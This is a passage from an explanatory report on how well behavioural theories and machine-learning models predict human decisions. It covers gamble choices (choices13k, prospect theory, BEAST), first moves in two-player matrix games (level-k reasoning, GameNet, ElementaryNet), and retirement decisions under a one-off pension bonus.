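That larger data set is choices13k. Bourgin and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems from the 2015 generator. Each person faced 20 problems, 16 with feedback and 4 without, and earned 75 cents plus a tenth of the winnings from one randomly chosen round. An average of 16 people answered each problem. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes Centaur, a language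 model whose training data later included choices13k.

With choices13k, the researchers could measure how much a theory helps at different amounts of data. They set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained networks on growing shares of the rest. With 1% of the training problems, or about 100, the network with random starting weights had an error of 0.039 and the pre-trained one 0.016. With a quarter of the training problems, the pre-trained network's error was only 0.0009 lower. With all of them, the errors were 0.00947 for the randomly initialized network and 0.00945 for the pre-trained one, though the pre-trained network needed fewer passes through the data to reach that level.

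Both networks were probably close to the noise ceiling by then. The ENO scores from the 2018 competition imply a variance between people of about 0.135 for described gambles. If the online workers differed from each other by a similar amount, then with 16 people per problem even a perfect forecast would have had an error of about 0.135/16 ≈ 0.0084. This rough figure suggests that the two networks performed about equally well partly because there was little left to learn about these averages.

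Few researchers can afford to test people on 13,000 problems. Reichman and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach called active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which problems to give people next so that each answer is as informative as possible.

### Theories with learnable parts

A network that predicts choices well may still not explain them. In 2021, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used choices13k to test theories as well as networks in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They kept the 9,831 problems with stated probabilities and feedback, trained on about 9,000 and tested on the rest.

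They wrote each theory as a network whose structure enforces the theory's assumptions, and let training fill in everything else. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ) × pᵢ

where xᵢ is a payoff, pᵢ is its probability and u is the utility function. Theorists normally pick a formula for u, such as a power function. Peterson and colleagues put a small network in its place, which can take almost any shape, and fed the resulting values into the softmax rule. They call such a model a **differentiable decision theory**, because the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the error.

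This makes it possible to test a whole class of theories at once. If training finds the best possible u, no other version of expected utility can do better on these data. If a model with fewer constraints then predicts better, the problem is in the assumptions of the class rather than the choice of formula.

Prospect theory, next in the hierarchy, replaces pᵢ with a learned weighting function π(pᵢ). "Value-based" theories are looser. They can combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way but still value each gamble separately. The loosest class is **context-dependent**, which here means that the value of one gamble can depend on what the other offers. This class is represented by an ordinary network that takes both gambles as input and outputs a choice rate.

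| Model | What it can learn | Agreement with the majority choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | One utility function and one weighting function | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each, and when to use them | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |

The learned utility function looked much like those economists had proposed. Each extra unit of payoff added less value than the one before, and gains and losses had different effects. The learned function still predicted choices better than any of the standard formulas, and needed only a quarter of the data to do so. The learned weighting function treated low and medium probabilities as larger than they are, but by much less than prospect theory usually assumes.

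Some rankings changed with the amount of data. Cumulative prospect theory, the usual modern version of prospect theory, beat the original version when there were only as many problems as in earlier experiments, but lost to it when there were thousands. BEAST beat the other models on small amounts of data but fell behind the unconstrained network on large amounts. The researchers tested 21 other published theories, and none outperformed prospect theory.

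The gap between the top and bottom of the table is 3.4 percentage points. Agreement with the majority is a coarse measure because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. It also has a ceiling below 100%, since a small group's majority can differ from the population's. If 55% of people would take a gamble, most of a group of 15 choosing once each would reject it about one time in three. Peterson and colleagues therefore ranked the models by MSE. Allowing context reduced MSE the most, and moving from prospect theory to value-based theories reduced it more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory.

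### What the other gamble changes

Valuing each gamble separately strongly restricts what a model can predict. Suppose 60% of people choose gamble A over gamble B, and 70% choose B over C, which gives odds of 1.5 and 2.33. If each gamble has a fixed value and the softmax rule turns values into choices, the odds of A over C must be the product of these, 3.5, so the model has to predict that 78% of people will choose A over C. A context-dependent predictor could forecast 78%, 60% or even 45%, depending on what people do.

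The other gamble could matter in several ways, so Peterson and colleagues ran a second round of models to narrow them down. They returned to the prospect theory formula and let the utility and weighting functions change with extra information.

- When the utility function could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, forecasts barely improved.
- When it could also depend on the payoffs in the competing gamble, they improved markedly.
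- Letting the weighting function depend on both gambles' probabilities added a little more.

People's choices in these problems are thus roughly consistent with multiplying payoffs by probabilities and adding the results, as in the classic theories. How much a given payoff counts varies from problem to problem and depends mostly on the other payoffs on offer.

### The mixture of theories

The contextual models still allow an unlimited number of utility functions. To find something simpler, Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems where the classic theories did worst compared with the unconstrained network. These were mainly problems where every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and problems where people chose between likely losses and high uncertainty. The researchers guessed that people use different strategies for different problems, and built a model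 that could do the same.

The mixture of theories model contains two utility functions and two weighting functions. One small network takes both gambles as input and determines how to blend the utility functions, and another does the same for the weighting functions. When one gamble is plainly worse, the model skips the valuation and predicts that people choose the worse gamble at a fixed, learned rate.

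For example, take a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing 50. A utility function that treats gains and losses alike gives it a value of 0. If a second function counts losses double, it gives a value of −25. When the first network puts a weight of 0.2 on the loss-averse function, the gamble is worth −5, and with a weight of 0.8 it is worth −20. Because the weight depends on both gambles, the same gamble can be worth −5 beside one alternative and −20 beside another. (These numbers are invented for illustration, as the model learns its own functions.)

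The model learned functions similar to those in existing theories. One utility function was symmetric and the other was loss-averse. One weighting function left probabilities almost unchanged, while the other inflated small ones, much as prospect theory does. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which utility function the model relied on. The smallest payoff and the number of losses best predicted which weighting function it relied on. The model predicted choices about as well when its blending networks received only the payoffs.

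The mixture matched the unconstrained network on held-out problems and needed less data. Reichman and colleagues explain that a theory should reach the same accuracy from fewer examples if it makes the same assumptions that an unconstrained network has learned. Problems that used the same function in the mixture also clustered together in the unconstrained network's hidden layers. These results are some evidence that the network had learned a way of valuing gambles that varies with the alternatives, not an elaborate hidden calculation. They are weaker evidence that people switch between strategies, since different mental processes could produce the same averages.

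The mixture also predicted the choices of individuals. After Peterson and colleagues adjusted its parameters to each participant, it predicted that person's other choices with an average MSE of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory.

### Learning the people or learning the data set

Held-out problems from choices13k come from the same website, payment scheme and pool of workers as the training problems, so a network could learn features of that setting and still score well. In 2024, another research group tested for this by training models on one data set and scoring them on others.

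A network pre-trained on BEAST and fine-tuned on the 2015 competition data, which came from students in a laboratory, had an MSE of 0.0053 on the 2015 test problems and 0.0277 on the choices13k test problems. Networks trained on choices13k did not predict the laboratory choices consistently well, and a random forest with psychological inputs transferred better. Every model did much better on the data set it was trained on than on the others.

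Both sets of problems came from the same generator, so the choices themselves must have differed. The critics compared forecasts from a laboratory-trained network and an online-trained network on thousands of problems to find where they differed. The differences depended on how much better one gamble was than the other, for instance in expected value. The raw payoffs and probabilities explained little of them.

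Laboratory and online choices differed clearly on problems with a dominated option. One gamble dominates another when it has at least as good a chance of paying any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. For example, a 50% chance of 10 dominates a 40% chance of 10. In the laboratory, people chose the better gamble between 84% and 100% of the time on 95% of such problems. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

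The critics suspected that the online choices were noisier, and tested this with a two-parameter model. The model assumes that some people guess at random and the rest choose like the laboratory students but less decisively. Its parameters are the share of people who guess and a factor below 1 that multiplies the log-odds of the laboratory forecast for everyone else. The best fit had 27.6% of people guessing and a factor of 0.62.

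The smaller log-odds reduce a laboratory forecast of 95% to about 86%, and adding the guessers reduces it to about 76%. Together, the two adjustments reduce a forecast of 60% only to about 55%. The noise therefore changes forecasts most where one option is clearly better, which is also where the two data sets disagree most.

Adding this noise to the laboratory-trained network reduced its error on the choices13k training problems from 0.0269 to 0.0149, closing more than half the gap to the networks trained on choices13k itself. The critics concluded that the online-trained networks had learned the noise along with the preferences, and that Peterson and colleagues had not shown that their theory holds for people in general. They particularly doubted the mixture's fixed rate for dominated gambles, because that rate would differ in a laboratory.

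Noise does not explain the whole gap, and the experiments also differed in their payments, number of rounds and order of feedback. The laboratory is also not an obvious standard for how people really choose. The critics themselves cite work in which laboratory participants often failed to follow instructions and online workers did better on an attention check. Anyone who wants to forecast online workers' choices needs to forecast their noise too. The comparison also put Peterson and colleagues' own network at a disadvantage, because it has no input for feedback or unknown probabilities. They had excluded problems with those features for that reason, but the critics included them. The other type of network did receive this information and had a similar problem with transfer.

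Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings on 1,000 new problems with new participants. Those participants also came from an online platform, so the replication does not show whether the findings hold in a laboratory.

### What theory adds when data are plentiful

A 2025 paper by Plonsky and colleagues, including Peterson, Bourgin, Reichman and Griffiths, bears directly on the objection. It tested BEAST-GB, the hybrid that won the 2018 competition, on two large data sets. The hybrid predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. So theory still helped at a scale where pre-training a network on BEAST had made almost no difference.

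They also report that BEAST-GB predicts choices in unseen experimental settings better than direct empirical generalisation, which uses people's choices in one setting as the forecast for another. Such forecasts can be poor even when the problem is identical. In the 4-or-3 problem, 42% of the students' choices were gambles before feedback and 65% by the end, so using the first figure to forecast the second gives a squared error of 0.053. A theory that describes how feedback changes choices can adjust the forecast for the new setting.

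*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* offers a reason why BEAST helps on data where it predicts poorly alone. Gradient boosting, which is built from decision trees, can use an inaccurate input as long as that input separates problems that lead to different choices. Reversing BEAST's forecasts, so that 80% became 20%, would make them useless on their own but equally useful to the trees. If online workers choose roughly as students do but with more noise, BEAST's forecasts would be too extreme but would still put the problems in about the right order. Gradient boosting could then learn to pull the forecasts towards 50%. This explanation is likely, but the experiments have not isolated it.

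Another approach is to train BEAST itself on large data sets. In *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky rewrote it as a differentiable function, so that a training algorithm can adjust its parameters as it would a network's weights. The developers of the original had to try out settings one by one. The rewritten model keeps BEAST's principles, so researchers can still interpret what it has learned.

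Researchers still disagree about which theory is best to build on. Agassi and Plonsky note in *Beyond analytic bounds* that large comparisons have reached opposite conclusions. He, Analytis and Bhatia (2022) compared 58 published models on the choices of individual people and found that a variant of cumulative prospect theory was best for gambles with only gains and for those with both gains and losses. The competitions favoured BEAST, but their main rankings were based on forecasts of group averages, and many of their problems included feedback. Plonsky argues in a talk abstract that first choices tend to be idiosyncratic, while repeated choices with feedback settle into more stable patterns that are easier to forecast. The type of choice may therefore affect both how the theories rank and how well any of them can predict.

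Pre-training on a theory also works outside gambles. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) applies it to experiments in which people learn concepts such as "the only blue or green object in the set". The researchers pre-trained a network on a Bayesian model, which works out how probable each possible concept is given the examples so far, and then fine-tuned it on people's answers. The original test was too easy because its held-out examples used concepts that also appeared in the fine-tuning data, so they tested the network on 11 concepts left out of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved the network's log-likelihood on these concepts by at least 481.7 points in each of five runs, so what it learned from people's answers carried over to new concepts.

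Behavioural theory has been less useful for gambles described in words. One option might be described as consistent and the other as exciting, with no payoffs or probabilities given. BEAST can't process such descriptions, and models without behavioural theory have predicted these choices better than theory-driven ones. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes two attempts to use the theory for these gambles. One was to pre-train language models on 20,000 numerical problems, with BEAST's forecasts as the answers. The other was to have language models extract BEAST-like features from the descriptions, then fit a regression to those features.

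## First moves in two-player matrix games

In a matrix game, an option's payoff depends on another person's choice, whereas in the gambles of the last two sections it depended on chance. Two players each choose an action without seeing the other's choice, and a table gives both payoffs for every combination. Initial play is what people do the first time they meet a game, with no practice or feedback. The reinforcement model that did well in Erev, Roth and colleagues' repeated games learns from a pair's earlier payoffs, and in initial play there are none.

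In the game below, the first number in each cell goes to the row player and the second to the column player.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 4, 1 | 4, 2 |

### Equilibrium, limited reasoning and noise

The column player gets 2 from Right and 1 from Left, whatever the row player does. A row player who notices this expects Right and chooses Down, which gives 4, over Up, which gives 1. Down and Right together form the game's only **Nash equilibrium**. Used as a prediction, this equilibrium implies that no row player will choose Up.

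In a **level-k** model, people differ in how many steps of this reasoning they take. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is level-0, so a level-1 row player values Up at (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and Down at 4, and chooses Up. This player ignores the column player's payoffs and values each row as a gamble with even odds. A level-2 player assumes the opponent is level-1. A level-1 column player chooses Right, so a level-2 row player chooses Down. Planning, in the sense of working out another person's reply, therefore starts at level 2.

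**Quantal response** adds noise to this reasoning through the softmax rule, so people make a mistake more often when it lowers their payoff only slightly. With λ = 1, a level-1 row player takes Up 73% of the time and a level-1 column player takes Left 27% of the time. Against that column player, Up has an expected payoff of about 3.15, and a level-2 row player takes it 30% of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds noisily to the other's actual noisy behaviour.

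| Predictor | Forecast share taking Up, no noise | Forecast share taking Up, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level-0 | 50% | 50% |
| Level-1 | 100% | 73% |
| Level-2 | 0% | 30% |
| Equilibrium | 0% | 30% |

Up is the better choice whenever the chance of Left is above 3/8, which happens when the column player's λ is below about 0.51. A row player who thinks two steps ahead but expects an opponent this careless should therefore take Up, just like someone who never considered the opponent.

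### Tests on ten earlier experiments

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten published data sets with 13,863 choices in 142 games, most of which had three actions per player. They fitted each model to 90% of the games and scored it by the probability it assigned to people's choices in the rest.

Wright and Leyton-Brown had to modify Nash equilibrium before they could measure how well it predicted choices. In 82% of the games, some people took actions that every equilibrium rules out, and a single such choice would have given the theory a likelihood of zero. They therefore assumed that a fraction of people choose at random, and the fraction that fitted best was well over half. Many games also have several equilibria. Even when they picked the equilibrium that best matched the test data, which a forecaster could not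 do in advance, the theory predicted significantly worse than the best behavioural model on most of the data sets.

The best model was quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994. It combines noise with levels 0 to 2, and it generally beat models that had only one of the two. The fitted version put 32% of people at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. In it, level-2 players greatly overestimated how noisy level-1 players are. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that this overestimate made up for an assumption the model lacked, that level-2 players may realise some opponents are level-0.

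In a cognitive hierarchy model, each player responds to the mix of players at all lower levels of reasoning. A version with two parameters, λ and the average number of reasoning steps, predicted choices better than Stahl and Wilson's version with five. On a held-out tenth of the data, about 1,400 choices, the two-parameter version gave people's actual choices a probability about 10¹¹⁰ times higher than random guessing did. This is a factor of about 1.2 per choice, or a typical probability of 0.4 instead of 0.33 in a game with three actions.

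In models of this family, most of the gain from deeper reasoning came from adding level 2. The exponent was 87 when the hierarchy stopped at level 1, 107 at level 2, 110 at level 3 and 111 at level 7. Predicting these choices requires some reasoning about the opponent's reply, but two or three steps are enough.

The recommended settings are λ = 0.20, with payoffs in cents, and an average of 1.12 steps. With these settings, the model predicts that 53% of row players take Up in the example game if each point is worth a cent. At ten cents a point, the overall forecast is still only about 55%, but the predicted share of level-1 players taking Up rises from 55% to 88%, while the share of level-2 players falls from 54% to 23%. The model could therefore forecast the overall share accurately while making large errors about the choices of players at each level.

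Even limited reasoning takes a lot of computation when players have many options. Wright and Leyton-Brown left out one data set whose games had 200 to 800 actions per player, because each round of fitting required averaging over up to 640,000 outcomes per game.

### Better rules for players who don't reason about others

Random choice is a crude description of level-0 play, and errors in it also affect predictions for higher levels, which respond to lower ones. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) searched for better descriptions among rules that use only general features of a game. The candidates included choosing the action with the best possible payoff, the best worst-case payoff, the smallest possible regret, the fairest outcome or the largest joint payoff. In the example game, all of these favour Up except the worst-case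 rule, which favours Down because Down guarantees 4.

A row player who takes Down may therefore have predicted the column player's choice, or may have avoided the risk of getting 1. Ordinary risk aversion can also lead to Down. With the square-root utility from the first section, a level-1 player values both Up and Down at 2, and a more risk-averse level-1 player takes Down.

Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, trained a machine learning algorithm on past experiments and examined the games where it predicted correctly but the economic models did not. Those games led them to add one parameter, for risk aversion, to the best economic model, which improved its predictions. They then collected choices in 200 new games on Mechanical Turk. On computer-generated games, they got even better predictions from a hybrid, which uses a decision tree to choose which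 of two economic models to apply to each game.

### Reasoning hidden inside a network

In 2016, Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown replaced hand-written level-0 rules with a neural network called GameNet. Its first part takes both players' payoffs as input and produces a level-0 forecast. The second part applies steps of strategic reasoning to that forecast, and training adjusts both parts together. Shuffling the rows or columns of a game shuffles GameNet's forecasts in the same way, so it doesn't have to learn that the order of the actions is irrelevant.

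D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, asked whether the first part really describes people who don't reason about others. They proved that it can do such reasoning by writing down weights that make it happen. In the example game, a network with those weights would work as follows:

1. Find the column player's highest payoff in each column, which is 1 for Left and 2 for Right.
2. Mark Right as the column with the higher value.
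3. Keep the row player's payoffs in that column, 1 and 4, and discard the others.
4. Favour the row with the higher remaining payoff, which is Down.

The part of GameNet that supposedly does not reason can predict the opponent's choice and respond to it. Nobody programmed this calculation into the network, but training could produce it.

D'Eon and colleagues then built ElementaryNet, a network that cannot predict the opponent's move and respond to it. It first reduces the two payoffs in each cell to one number, such as the row player's own payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum or their difference. A separate network turns each of these simplified tables into a forecast, and ElementaryNet outputs a weighted average of the forecasts. Predicting that the column player will take Right requires the column player's payoffs, and responding with Down requires the row player's, but no simplified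 table contains both. ElementaryNet can still reproduce a level-1 player using only the row player's payoffs, because such a player ignores the opponent's payoffs.

The networks were compared on 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 studies. Training and testing were repeated 250 times with different splits because the results depended heavily on which games were in the test set.

| First part of the predictor | No added reasoning | With one added level of noisy best response |
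|---|---|---|
| GameNet | Similar to a five-parameter behavioural model | Much better |
| ElementaryNet | Worse than a two-parameter behavioural model | Similar to GameNet |

On its own, ElementaryNet, a flexible network that can't consider opponents' incentives, predicted choices less accurately than a formula with two parameters. This is strong evidence that some people in these experiments did consider them. Adding one level in which players respond to ElementaryNet's forecast of their opponents closed the gap with GameNet. More levels made the predictions worse, and D'Eon and colleagues suggest that the more flexible combination may have fitted chance patterns in the training data.

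GameNet's first part did reasonably well without an explicit reasoning step, probably because it had learned something similar internally. The first section suggested that a large network might do this.

### Ninety thousand choices in generated games

Wright and Leyton-Brown took their 142 games from researchers who had often designed them to test a particular theory. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used 2,416 computer-generated games, 17 times as many. Each player had two actions, and payoffs were whole numbers from 1 to 50.

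The researchers sorted possible games into 144 types by how each player ranks the four outcomes, and sampled 142 of these types. In most types, at least one player has an action that is better whatever the other does. The researchers generated fewer examples of each of those types so that easy games wouldn't make up too much of the data.

On the recruitment site Prolific, 4,673 people in the United States each played 20 games, making 93,460 choices in total. They faced a new opponent in every game and saw no results until the end. Each received $2 plus a bonus of up to 50 cents based on one randomly chosen game.

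The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from the eight payoffs alone, the share of people choosing each row. They scored the other models by completeness, with random guessing at 0% and the network at 100%. This 100% benchmark differs from the lookup-table ceiling in the first section because a network can miss real patterns.

The errors below are from Zhu, Peterson and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same title, which lists every variant. The ENO column is a rough estimate from those errors and the average of about 39 people per game. All the models except Nash equilibrium and the network include risk aversion and noise.

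| Model | MSE | Completeness | Approximate ENO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 22% | 1 |
| Level-1, same settings for every game | 0.0218 | 82% | 10 |
| Level-2 with beliefs about others' noise, same settings for every game | 0.0182 | 86% | 12 |
| Level-2, with both kinds of noise varying by game | 0.0109 | 96% | 25 |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3, with levels and noise varying by game | 0.0096 | 97% | 32 |
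| Neural network | 0.0073 | 100% | 56 |

The 22% completeness figure overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicts choices. The preprint gives 24%, which the researchers calculated only from R², the share of variation in choice rates that a forecast accounts for. The mean squared error of Nash equilibrium is much higher than the 0.0875 of random guessing. Like the priority heuristic, Nash equilibrium makes all-or-nothing forecasts in many games.

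A level-1 player ignores the opponent's payoffs, yet a level-1 model with the same settings for every game reached 82%. Deeper reasoning added little. Level-2, level-3 and quantal response equilibrium models all scored about 86% once they allowed for beliefs about others' noise. Something other than the number of reasoning steps had to account for the rest of the gap to the network.

### Noise that depends on the game

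Zhu and colleagues suspected that the problem was using the same settings for every game. They kept the formulas for expected utility and noisy choice but let neural networks set the parameters after reading the payoff table. For each game, the networks set

- how sharply players respond to differences in expected utility
- how sharply players expect their opponents to respond
- what share of players reason at each level from 0 to 3

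The ordinary formulas then turn these settings into a forecast. In the example game, the networks might set a low sensitivity for row players, whose best choice depends on the opponent, and a high one for column players, who only need to notice that Right always gives them a higher payoff.

This is the interpretable model in the fifth row of the table, with a completeness of 97%. A version that held everyone at level 2 and varied only the noise reached 96%. Most of the improvement came from varying the players' own noise, which is how reliably they act on their own calculations. According to the preprint, level-2 models reached 94% when only this noise varied by game. When only the players' beliefs about their opponent's noise varied, completeness was 74%, lower than with fixed settings.

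The fitted players were about eight times as sensitive to payoffs as they expected their opponents to be, with average sensitivities of 9.28 and 1.09. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a similar gap in the older data, and their explanation could apply here. The level-2 player in this model assumes all its opponents are level-1, so it may have to overestimate their noise to account for people who choose at random.

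### Measuring how hard a game is

The researchers then investigated which games make people's choices noisy. They listed 18 features of a game and used a LASSO regression, which drops inputs that add little, to predict the noise the network had assigned. Seven features remained, and their weighted sum is the **complexity index**.

An equilibrium that gives both players their highest possible payoff reduced complexity the most. Complexity increased with the spread of a player's payoffs, the player's highest payoff, and how far that payoff exceeds the opponent's highest. It also increased with the number of reasoning steps needed to reach a stable choice, which in the example is two for the row player and one for the column player.

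Another feature, excess dissimilarity, measures how much a player's options trade off against each other. If the row player's payoffs are a and b for Up and c and d for Down, it is

(|a − c| + |b − d|)/2 − |(a + b)/2 − (c + d)/2|

For the row player in the example, this is (5 + 3)/2 − 1 = 3, because Up is better against Left and worse against Right. For the column player, it is 0, because Right is better in both rows.

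Zhu and colleagues tested the index on 500 new games with 1,008 new people, who also rated how certain they were of each choice. People took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.23) and felt less certain (0.24). In these games, their choices also depended less on the difference in expected utility. The direction is as predicted, but the index explains only about 5% of the variation in either response time or certainty.

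The index also simplifies what the network learned. It accounts for 33% of the variation in players' own noise, and a similar regression accounts for 2% of the variation in their beliefs about others' noise. Replacing the networks with these readable formulas would probably reduce accuracy a good deal.

### What the restored machinery costs

The interpretable model brings back optimisation. It calculates each option's expected utility, predicts the opponent's reply and responds to it, up to three steps deep. The networks only estimate how well people carry out this calculation in a particular game.

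The loss in accuracy is small when measured by completeness, which drops by three points, but noticeable when measured by the estimated ENO, which drops from about 56 to 32. ENO is more sensitive to small differences near the ceiling.

The full interpretable model uses three networks, while the plain forecaster uses one. Each network in the study has three hidden layers of 300 units, or about 180,000 weights, so the interpretable model doesn't take less computation to build or run. Its advantage is that users can interpret each forecast in terms of levels and noise.

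Its 97% score is also weaker evidence for the theory than it might seem. With two actions, a freely varying sensitivity can produce any choice rate from 50% to 100% for the option with the higher expected utility. The theory then determines only which option is more popular, and the network determines by how much. Letting the mix of levels vary loosens even that restriction, because level-1 and level-2 players can favour different options.

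However, when the researchers trained the model on the first experiment and tested it on the 500 new games, its error was 0.0081, half that of the level-2 model with fixed settings. The preprint gives the plain network exactly the same error and standard error on these games as in the main experiment. This may be a copying mistake, so the gap between the model and the plain network on new games is uncertain.

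The plain network's lead doesn't prove that reasoning about opponents is unnecessary, because the network receives both players' payoffs and, like GameNet, could have learned to predict the opponent's choice internally. D'Eon and colleagues settled the question for their data by blocking that calculation, but Zhu and colleagues ran no comparable test.

They also left out the two types of game that have no equilibrium without randomising. In these games, each player wants to change their choice after working out the other's, so more steps of reasoning never settle on an answer. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a few steps are enough when two people try to outguess each other.

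## Retirement under a temporary pension offer

The value of retiring now depends on what a worker could do later. Someone who retires this year gives up the chance to retire next year on better terms. In *Three Models of Retirement*, Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) tested how much of this foresight a model must include to predict people's choices, and whether an exact calculation predicts them better than a simplified one.

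The three economists had the personnel records of 993 male, non-managerial office workers at a large American company, all aged 50 or over at the start of 1980. They fitted their models to the workers' decisions in 1980, then forecast the departure rate at each age in 1982, when the company offered a one-off bonus of 3 to 12 months' pay to older workers who left that year. By then, 800 of the 993 workers were still there. The workers had not expected the offer, so it did not affect their choices in 1980. The records show who left but not what they did next, so some of the departures counted as retirements were probably moves to other jobs.

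The company's ordinary pension already gave people reasons to look several years ahead. For one 50-year-old with 20 years of service, leaving at once was worth about $28,000 in future benefits. Working until 60 and then leaving was worth about $184,000 in wages and benefits, valued at the same date. The value of his benefits jumped at 55, from about $33,000 to $56,000, which was more than a year's pay, then barely changed until 60. After 62 or 63, the benefits he lost by staying offset nearly all of his extra wages. At 53, a worker who looked only one year ahead would miss the jump at 55.

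### Probit, option value and dynamic programming

A **probit** model takes a weighted sum of a worker's circumstances and uses the normal curve to turn it into a probability of leaving. Lumsdaine and colleagues tried ten versions. The inputs included age, next year's expected pay, the present value of the pension, and the accrual, which is how much that value changes if the person works one more year. Most versions look no more than one year ahead.

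The **option value** model, which Stock and Wise had developed earlier, compares retiring now with retiring at every later age up to 70, when the company made people stop. For a worker aged t, the value of retiring at age r is

V(r) = Σ β^(s−t) × Y_s^γ + Σ β^(s−t) × (k × B_s(r))^γ

The first sum covers the years of work before r, with wages Y_s at each age s, and the second covers the years of retirement, with benefits B_s(r). β sets how much next year's income counts compared with this year's, γ is the power that turns income into utility, and k is how much more a dollar is worth when the worker doesn't have to work for it. The full model also weights each year by the chance of being alive and adds random terms for factors missing from the records. The option value is the highest V(r) for any later retirement age minus the value of retiring now. The model forecasts that the worker stays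 if the option value is positive, and it repeats the calculation a year later with updated wages.

**Dynamic programming** works backwards from the last decision. At 70 the worker has to retire. At 69 he compares retiring with working one more year. At 68 he compares retiring with working one more year and then making the better choice at 69, given what he has learned by then. Repeating this step back to his present age gives the value of staying. Both models search over future dates, so they involve more optimisation than the one-step comparisons at the start of the report.

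The models differ in how they treat new information. Suppose retiring now is worth 100 and retiring next year is worth 99. Retiring in two years will be worth either 120 or 70, with equal chance, and the worker will learn which one next year. The option value model averages the two outcomes before comparing dates, so it values retiring in two years at 95. The best later date is then next year, at 99, which is still worth less than retiring now, so the model forecasts retirement now.

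In the dynamic programming model, the worker can decide after he hears the news. If it is good, he stays for the 120. If it is bad, he retires next year for 99. Working on is therefore worth (120 + 99)/2 = 109.5, and the model forecasts that he stays. The option value rule averages the payoffs for each retirement date and then takes the highest average. Dynamic programming takes the highest payoff under each outcome of the news and then averages, which can never give a lower value. Given the same preferences, the option value model therefore undervalues staying.

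### Forecasts for 1982

The table shows the percentage of workers at each age who left. The dynamic programming column comes from the first of two versions of that model, which differ in the distribution of their random terms.

| Age | 1981, actual | 1982, actual | 1982, option value | 1982, dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| 56 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
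| 57 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 23.2 | 26.4 |
| 58 | 3.6 | 17.5 | 29.9 | 38.4 |
| 59 | 1.4 | 35.2 | 33.5 | 43.0 |
| 60 | 11.3 | 42.5 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| 61 | 15.9 | 50.8 | 44.8 | 60.4 |
| 62 | 28.1 | 56.6 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| 63 | 27.6 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 69.3 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 71.4 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| 65 | 60.0 | 89.5 | 45.4 | 54.3 |

Both models forecast a large rise in departures, although neither was fitted to data that included a bonus. Averaged over ages 55 to 64, each misses the actual rate by about 10.5 percentage points. Repeating the previous year's rates, from 1981, would have missed by 22. Both models forecast too many departures between 55 and 58. The dynamic programming model forecasts too many up to 63, while the option value model forecasts too few from 61 onwards. At 55, 56 and 57, the 1981 rates were closer to the actual rates than either model's forecasts.

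These errors accumulate. If 100 workers aged 50 left at the rates observed at each age in 1982, 60 would leave before turning 60. The option value model predicts 76, and the dynamic programming model predicts 83.

The probit models did much worse, for different reasons. One version's only input was an option value that Lumsdaine and colleagues had calculated with guessed preferences (k = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0.95). It looked ahead to age 70 but forecast almost no response to the bonus. When they kept γ at 1 but estimated k and β from the workers' choices, k was 1.9, and the option value model's chi-square error on the 1982 departures was 44 instead of 180 (lower is better). Looking ahead helped a great deal once the model also had a reasonable estimate of the workers' preferences.

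Adding age to this probit made it fit the 1980 departures well, but it still forecast almost no response to the bonus, because a weight on age does not measure the effect of money.

A version with pension values and accruals fitted the 1980 data better than either forward-looking model but greatly overpredicted the 1982 departures. Its weight on the pension accrual was roughly −9 per $100,000. If a $10,000 bonus counts as money a worker loses by staying, that weight raises a 10% chance of leaving to about 35%. The weight was estimated from much smaller differences between workers, which could not show whether it would hold for a bonus this large.

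The safest reading is that exact planning brought little or no improvement, and the evidence that it did worse is weak. Lumsdaine and colleagues conclude that the option value model was slightly better at forecasting 1982. However, their chi-square statistics favour dynamic programming, the exact calculation, which scored 24 to 34, compared with 38 to 44 for option value and 57 for the best probit. The two forward-looking models tie on average error in the table.

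James Smith, an economist at the research organisation RAND, pointed out in a comment on the later work that companies make such offers when they want to shrink. Workers may therefore leave because their prospects have become worse, and not only for the bonus, but none of the models includes this. Sylvester Schieber, who worked for a benefits consultancy, noted that the models forecast how many people leave but had not been tested on which ones. Employers care about which workers leave because these offers have a reputation for losing them their best ones.

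Schieber also proposed a rule that requires much less calculation. He argued that most workers never calculate the present value of an income. Instead, they look at former colleagues who have retired, see which ones live the way they would like to, and leave once their own circumstances match. *Three Models of Retirement* did not test this rule, and the company's records would not have been enough to do so because they do not show whom each worker knew.

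### Why the exact calculation added so little

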